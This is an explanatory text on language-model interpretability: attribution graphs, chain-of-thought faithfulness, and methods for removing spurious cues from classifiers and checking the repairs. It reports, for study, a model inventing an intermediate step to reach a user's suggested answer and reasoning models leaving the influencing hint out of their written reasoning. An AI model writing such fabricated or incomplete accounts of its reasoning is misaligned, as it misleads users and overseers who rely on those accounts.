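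In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way to map these steps. They train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of features, the same kind of unit that Solinsky and Pakhomov used to study plural nouns. Each feature reads the vector at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The substitute is trained to reproduce the original outputs while keeping only a few features active at a time.

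For a particular prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation constants fixed and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original. The result reproduces the model's output exactly. It also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

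where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of these effects, including those from error terms and input tokens. Drawn as a network, they form an attribution graph. The researchers remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which costs about a fifth of the explained behaviour, and group the remaining features by meaning.

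In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model is given a calculation that involves multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model has no calculator and can't compute this cosine directly, but it writes out a calculation in which the cosine is 0.8 and the answer is 4.

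The graph shows that the model got 0.8 from the user's suggested answer of 4. Features for the suggested "4" and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 activate features for dividing 4 by 5, which promote a number beginning with 0.8. When the researchers suppressed these groups of features in the original model, it became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written calculation to arrive at the new one.

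In the same test on a calculation the model can do, the square root of 0.64, it computed the root of 64 correctly whatever answer the user suggested. The model can therefore write a real calculation and an invented one in much the same style. If the user's answer were right, a benchmark that grades only final answers would count both as correct.

Changing the suggested answer is enough to show that the model relies on it, even without a graph. The graph also shows that the model works backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate step that would produce it. It doesn't explain why the model uses the suggestion at all, because the method takes the attention weights as given.

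### What the graphs cost and what they miss

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Interpreting a graph then takes a trained person one to two hours, and testing the interpretation takes longer. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

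Because the graphs treat attention weights as fixed, they can miss steps that would reveal a shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph shows that it answered "B" because it had identified the text after "(B)" as the correct answer, but not how it determined that 1945 was right. If it had chosen the option because of its position in the list, that step could also be missing from the graph. The graphs also leave out inactive features, so they don't show when a model gave an answer because something suppressed a refusal.

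The substitute may also work differently from the model it imitates. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The error terms make the outputs match but are themselves unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both versions, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. They therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses to test on the original model.

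Automation has made the labelling much cheaper. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe and group the features in graphs of Gemma-2-2B, for about $0.05 per small graph and $0.60 per large one. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found the unstated middle step (Texas) in 97 of 100 prompts. The researchers also labelled 1,000 graphs of ordinary Wikipedia sentences and used another model to select ten for human review, two of which proved interesting. But the labels were too coarse to show how Gemma does arithmetic, the task for which Tan and colleagues most needed a finer tool. Patel, Zhang and Hu also knew the middle step in advance, so the 97% doesn't measure how often the system would find an unexpected shortcut.

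### Asking the model for its reasons

Reading what the model writes about its own reasoning takes far less effort. Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and researchers often treat it as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning in their methods or safety arguments.

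The paper sets out separate requirements for such an account to be faithful. The written steps must matter, so that changing one can change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning as a whole. The account must also include every important cause, which an explanation can fail to do even if it meets the first two requirements. In the cosine example, the final answer may well depend on the written 0.8, since changing it to 0.6 might give 3 instead of 4. The text would still be misleading because it leaves out where 0.8 came from.

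Models often omit such causes from their chains of thought. In experiments by Chen and colleagues that the paper describes, the prompt contained a suggested answer, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava have warned that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought that doesn't mention the suggestion could still describe other steps that affected the answer. But someone looking for shortcuts needs to find the omitted cause.

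More recent work examines when a model's answer depends on its written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a chain of thought, checks whether the rest of the text follows them, and links the result to task difficulty. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews evidence that answers are often independent of the written reasoning, even when it is long and plausible. The dependence is stronger on problems that need more computation and in models trained specifically to reason. Larger models without that training tend to produce answers that don't rely on their written reasoning, so size alone doesn't create the dependence.

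*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) draws on studies suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that models can also keep writing long after they have settled on one. A developer therefore has more reason to trust the text on a hard calculation than on a question the model could answer at once. But the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 still didn't mention the suggested answer most of the time, so training a model to use its written steps evidently doesn't make it list everything that influenced them.

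Some newer tests compare a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. One method reviewed in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* removes the information in a written step from the model's weights and measures how the prediction changes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks the content of the model's internal vectors and of its visible text as the reasoning proceeds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two developed more similarly in faithful chains of reasoning than in unfaithful ones, particularly near the end. This comparison could help flag suspicious answers, but it wouldn't identify the cue that led to them.

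### Who can use these methods

AttnLRP, attribution graphs and both of these newer tests require access to the model's weights or internal vectors. Usually only the company that made a closed model can apply them to it, as when Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone with suitable hardware can run AttnLRP on an open model after adapting the code to its architecture. The free software package *circuit-tracer* computes and displays attribution graphs, but only for models that already have trained transcoders. Transcoders trained for the original version of a model may not accurately describe a fine-tuned version.

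A customer who can only send prompts to a model can still compute leave-one-out scores for the difference between two possible next tokens if the service returns token probabilities. Removing tokens one at a time from an average GAIA2 prompt would take more than 12,000 calls, so it makes sense to remove whole messages or paragraphs first and then divide the ones that affect the score. Without probabilities, the customer can repeat the test from the cosine example by changing the suspected cue, running the prompt several times and checking whether the answer follows the cue. The model's written reasoning is a good place to look for cues, but the customer should also test parts of the prompt that do not appear in it.

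## Repairing the model and checking the repair

If the tests confirm that a film classifier relies on ratings such as "7/10", the developer can change the training data, the training loss, the features inside the network, or only the network's last layer.

| What changes | Example for the film classifier | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Delete the ratings, or add reviews whose rating disagrees with the label | A way to find or write the examples |
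| Loss | Penalise the model when a rating gets a high attribution | A list of forbidden words, and an explanation method that works during training |
| Internal features | Switch off the parts of the network that respond to ratings | A way to tell what each part responds to |
| Last layer | Keep the features but relearn their weights on data where ratings don't predict the label | A balanced dataset |

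Deleting a known cue from the data is the simplest repair. Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that it also works better than penalising the model for using the cue. But deletion is a poor option if the cue is sometimes relevant. A hate-speech classifier should not flag a news report because it contains "black" or "Muslim", but it may need those words to recognise whom a post is attacking.

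### Penalising the explanation

A penalty on explanations leaves the word in the text but discourages the model from relying on it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the basic form for neural networks. (This is a different team from the Ross and colleagues who edited film reviews.) Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, their loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n)}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda \underbrace{\sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p(k \mid x_n)\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}$$

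The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes wrong reasons. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, which made this penalty similar in size to the loss for wrong answers. They chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because a confident model can have small gradients even for inputs that it properly uses.

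In one test, a network could classify every image correctly by checking either whether the four corners had the same colour or whether three pixels at the top had different colours. The network always learned the corner rule, but penalising its gradients at the corners made it learn the other rule. This required annotations for about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some annotated images. Ross and colleagues reason that the method should work if explanations "faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior".

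Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which scores a phrase's own contribution $\beta$. The developer picks a set of tokens $S$ in each text $x_i$ and a target score $e_{i,S}$, usually zero:

$$L = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \rVert_1$$

A softmax first puts the scores on the scale of probabilities. Penalising a gradient requires computing the gradient of that gradient, which more than doubles the memory training needs. Contextual decomposition avoids this because it calculates $\beta$ during the forward pass.

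In their text experiments, Rieger and colleagues trained an LSTM on short film reviews in which they had planted cues, then tested it on reviews where the cues no longer indicated the label.

| Cue in the training data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive reviews, "video" in negative ones | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" in one class, "a" in the other | 57.8% | 68.2% |
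| "she" in positive reviews, "he" in negative ones | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The pronouns appeared in only about 2% of the training data, so the last row counts only test sentences that contain one of them. The gains are large, but the researchers knew which words to penalise and could have deleted "text" and "video" instead. Measuring how much of the damage the penalty repaired would also require the accuracy of an LSTM trained on unaltered reviews.

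The target score can also be nonzero. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the ordinary network recommended incarceration for 47% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Hiding race from the network hardly helped (44% and 23%), since other information, such as age, differs between the groups. Training the network to give race and its interactions more importance lowered the rates to 39% and 20%.

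### Identity words in hate-speech classifiers

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied a penalty to a naturally occurring shortcut. They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and listed 25 identity words that a simpler classifier had associated with hate speech. To check for false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these words and assumed that none was hate speech.

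The explanation method, Sampling and Occlusion, applies leave-one-out to the "hate" logit minus the "non-hate" logit and averages the result over many versions of the neighbouring words, which a language model generates. The resulting score $\phi(w)$ reflects what the word contributes regardless of its neighbours. Adding $\alpha \sum_w \phi(w)^2$ to the loss therefore discourages the model from treating "Muslim" as hateful in itself but still lets it use the word in context.

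| Training | F1 on Gab posts | News articles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty on plain leave-one-out scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.1 | 89.4% |
| Penalty on Sampling and Occlusion, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty on Sampling and Occlusion, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7 | 90.1% |

With the stronger penalty, BERT raised about as few false alarms as it did when the words were deleted, and its F1 was three points higher. Penalising plain leave-one-out scores did little better than deletion, probably because those scores include the word's interactions with its context. Kennedy and colleagues report an improvement on both measures, but only the weaker penalty improved both, and its F1 gain of 1.6 points is small compared with the variation between the ten training runs.

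All these penalties need a cue with a position in the text. For a cue such as length, Han and Tsvetkov penalise the influence of training examples. The extra loss is the squared gap between the average influence of training examples with the same cue and of those with a different one, all with the same label:

$$J = (\bar I_{\text{same}} - \bar I_{\text{different}})^2$$

Training alternates between this loss and the ordinary one. In controlled tests, the method beat adversarial training, a standard way of making a network's internal vectors uninformative about a cue. But the method needs a cue label for every training example it uses.

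### What later tests found

The gradient penalty has proved unreliable. Rieger and colleagues found that its effect depends on the cue. When a grey patch in a corner of the image revealed which digit the image showed, the penalty raised accuracy from 60% to 99%. When the digit's colour revealed it, accuracy on digits with inverted colours was 0.2% with or without the gradient penalty, and 31% with contextual decomposition.

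Tao and Shokri tested the gradient penalty on small image datasets, with 30 models for each setting, and it rarely beat ordinary training. They say this is because attributions are an unreliable guide to what a model uses, and because the two parts of the loss can push the weights in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. Their own method alternates between a step that improves the answers and a step that makes the network's features for the whole image resemble its features for the relevant part alone.

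They checked the result on new shapes that follow the same rule. Models trained to tell whether a triangle points up or down also had to classify pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. After training on 100 triangles, half pointing each way, ordinary models classified 67.3% of the pentagons correctly, models with the gradient penalty 60.5%, and models trained by the new method 85.5%.

Delzer and Bender found that repairs based on explanations generally beat other repairs on image classifiers, but they did not test the original gradient penalty. The most consistent method in their study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses explanations to change the training data. It adds edited images that would reverse the model's prediction, to break the link between cue and label. These newer results weaken the case for gradient penalties in particular. Both studies used images, so they don't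 settle whether penalties on contextual decomposition or Sampling and Occlusion work for text.

### Asking people what to switch off

A penalty needs a list of forbidden inputs, which people can help write. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to repair a language model. Thirteen dealt with classifying single texts, only two used pretrained models such as BERT, and four simulated the human feedback. In a 2016 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers looked at LIME explanations for ten predictions and marked the words that should not affect the prediction. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this three times, and the model generalised better after each round.

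Such repairs can also go wrong, because fixes to individual predictions may together make the model worse. Lay people tend to correct only the few features that surprise them most, and they are bad at adjusting importance scores by a particular amount. Researchers have used feedback to adjust a model's parameters directly, change its data or alter its training, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that compared these approaches.

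Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked people about parts of the model instead of single predictions. Their classifiers were convolutional networks with 30 features, each of which responds to certain phrases of two to four words. For each feature, a word cloud showed the phrases from the training data that activated it most. Ten crowd workers chose the class that the phrases suggested, or said that it could be either. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers switched it off:

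$$p = \text{softmax}\big((W \odot Q) f + b\big)$$

Here $f$ holds the 30 feature values and $W$ holds the last layer's weights. The mask $Q$ is 0 for the disabled features and 1 for the others. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, on the original data. They repaired three networks for each task and averaged the results.

One task was to distinguish Christian from atheist posts in old newsgroups. The networks had learned to treat the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider, as signs of atheism. About 14 features were disabled based on the workers' answers. Afterward, macro-F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, where the names didn't help, but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts. A useful control would be to disable 14 features at random.

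For biographies of surgeons and nurses, about 11 features were disabled based on the workers' answers. One measure of how far false-positive rates differ between genders fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. But the workers kept features that responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise", which contain both a legitimate cue and a gendered word. When one annotator disabled every feature with prominent gendered words, the bias fell further, and macro-F1 was 0.933, compared with 0.950 before any repair.

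The same procedure increased the gender bias of a classifier for abusive language. Many of the features the workers chose to keep responded to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned women. Disabling every feature with gendered words, 18 of the 30, reduced most of the bias measures but lowered macro-F1 by four points.

People also have to read a word cloud for every feature. That is feasible for 30 features, but BERT-base has 768 features before its last layer. The method was less promising for LSTMs, whose features were harder to show in word clouds.

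### Deleting features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder might separate gender from surgery more cleanly, because it has many more features and each should be more specific. The Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark tests this. It automates a 2024 method by Marks and colleagues in which people choose the features to delete.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the benchmark on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They first trained a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Next they found the 20 autoencoder features that contributed most to predicting gender and set them to zero. They then trained the classifier again and tested it on biographies with a balanced mix of genders and professions. The score is

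$$S = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on the balanced test. $A_{\text{biased}}$ belongs to the original classifier, $A_{\text{deleted}}$ to the one trained without the 20 features, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ to one trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means that the deletion did not help, and a score of 1 means that it worked as well as balanced data.

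The best scores for the four pairs of professions were 0.066, 0.045, 0.029 and 0.013, so deleting features closed between 1% and 7% of the gap. These scores came from eight autoencoders trained in sequence, each on what the earlier ones failed to reproduce. Eight autoencoders trained independently did worse. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the independent autoencoders contained so many copies of the gender features that deleting 20 left others in place.

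Better autoencoders may help. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) constrain the direction that detects a feature to match the direction that writes it back into the model's vector. The constraint consistently improved benchmark scores on Pythia-160M. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, it helped only when the autoencoder used more than about 110 features at a time.

Even cleanly deleting spurious features would not repair a model that fails for another reason. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B and tested them on altered text. They suspected that spurious features made the probes do badly, so they had a language model rank each probe's eight features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example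 above a random negative one. On two of the three tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost on the altered text.

The relevant features themselves did not generalise. One probe was meant to detect the phrase "living room", and its best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French. The feature responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations were not the main reason the probes failed to generalise.

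### Retraining against confirmed cues

UNMASK, the system that proposes cues as lines of code and confirms them with edits, can reuse that code for repair. Ravuru and Srivastava run the code on the training data to group examples by label and by whether they contain the cue. Several repair methods need these groups, which people usually have to label by hand.

For natural language inference, the best method was a product of experts. A small model predicts the label only from which cues are present, and training combines its predictions with those of the main model. If the cues already give the right answer, the main model gains little by learning them too. A version that also reweights the groups raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three training runs. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's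 accuracy on HANS rose by 4.08 points from 74.5%. BERT's 65% is still poor on a test where guessing gives 50%, so the repair weakened its word-overlap shortcut but did not remove it.

For toxic comments, retraining only the last layer on equal-sized groups worked best. The table shows accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by toxicity and the identity mentioned.

| Repair | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
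| None | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer, groups from UNMASK | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Erasing the cues' internal directions | 65.4% | 64.6% |

An earlier study by Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy with groups labelled by hand. UNMASK matches that without using demographic labels in training, although measuring worst-group accuracy still requires them. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

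A method that works on one task may fail on another. In natural language inference, retraining BERT's last layer lowered its score on ordinary pairs by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Erasing the internal directions that represent the cues lowered the score by about 15 points. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining the last layer cannot correct grammatical patterns spread across three labels.

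They also suggest that repairs should target only confirmed cues. On IMDB, where the edits confirmed no cues, BERT's accuracy was 92.1% without a repair, 91.9% after retraining the last layer and 92.0% with the product of experts. However, these accuracies were measured on ordinary reviews, where even a successful repair would help little. In the toxicity experiment, leaving the one cue that failed the stricter test out of the repair raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

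### When the explanation improves and the behaviour does not

The main risk in these repairs is that training can often lower the penalty while the model still relies on the cue. Suppose a rating is the only input, its value is 1, and the logit is $w$ times that value. If the developer penalises the gradient of the probability $p$, the penalised quantity is $p(1-p)w$. This falls from 0.21 to 0.0005 when $w$ rises from 2 to 10, although the model now depends on the rating five times as strongly. In a heatmap of the same gradients, the repair would appear to have worked.

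Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of log probabilities, which they found worked best. With two classes, the penalised quantity is $(1-2p)w$, which is large when the model is confident, so the model can no longer lower the penalty by becoming more confident. But any gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input. In the earlier example with "3/10" and "dreadful", a gradient penalty on the rating would be 0, so it would not correct a model that can decide on the rating alone.

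A model can also keep an explanation penalty low by ignoring its input. On the coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues penalised expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 10%, which is chance, because the network gave the same answer for every image. Its explanations would attribute nothing to colour, but the network had not learned to use shape.

A repair can fail even when people choose which features to remove. Crowd workers removed the abuse classifier's features that looked irrelevant, and the remaining word clouds looked more sensible, but the model classified texts about women less fairly than before.

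For the same reason, a heatmap from the explanation method used in the penalty is weak evidence of a repair. Kennedy and colleagues show that after training with their penalty, "muslim" dropped 1,855 places in a ranking of words by importance, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose. But they ranked the words by their Sampling and Occlusion scores, and training had pushed that score towards zero for "muslim". The drop in false alarms on news articles is better evidence, because the penalty did not measure it.

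### Checks after a repair

The table lists checks that could expose a failed repair of the film classifier. The developer should set aside the data for these checks before starting the repair.

| Check | Sign that the repair failed |
|---|---|
| Classify new reviews whose rating disagrees with the verdict | The model still follows the rating |
| Edit the rating in new reviews and leave the rest alone | The logit shifts as much as it did before the repair |
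| Explain the predictions with a method that the penalty did not use | The rating still gets a high score |
| Remove the rating together with other strong cues | The rating matters once the other cues are gone |
| Search again for unknown cues | Another shortcut, such as "two thumbs up", has replaced the rating |
| Repeat the repair with random words or features as the target | The random version improves the results just as much |

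Data on which the cue fails provides the strongest evidence because it tests the model's behaviour directly. Tao and Shokri built their new shapes for this reason. The test data should differ from the examples used in the repair, because a model trained on reviews with swapped ratings may learn to recognise that kind of edit. Several training runs are also necessary, since the HANS scores after UNMASK's repair varied between runs by more than RoBERTa's gain.

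The comparison should include accuracy on ordinary data, but a small drop there does not mean that the repair failed. A shortcut that matched the labels in the original data produced correct predictions, and the repaired model loses any that it cannot make from other evidence. In the more successful text repairs above, accuracy fell by one to three points. If accuracy doesn't change, the model either has replaced the shortcut with other evidence or is still using it, and the tests on shifted data can show which.

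The developer should also count each kind of error separately. Ravuru and Srivastava compared product-of-experts classifiers for toxic comments that used either UNMASK's cues or a simple list of words linked to toxicity. The classifier with UNMASK's cues wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of eight identity groups, which included groups defined by religion or sexual orientation, but it also missed more toxic comments about each group.
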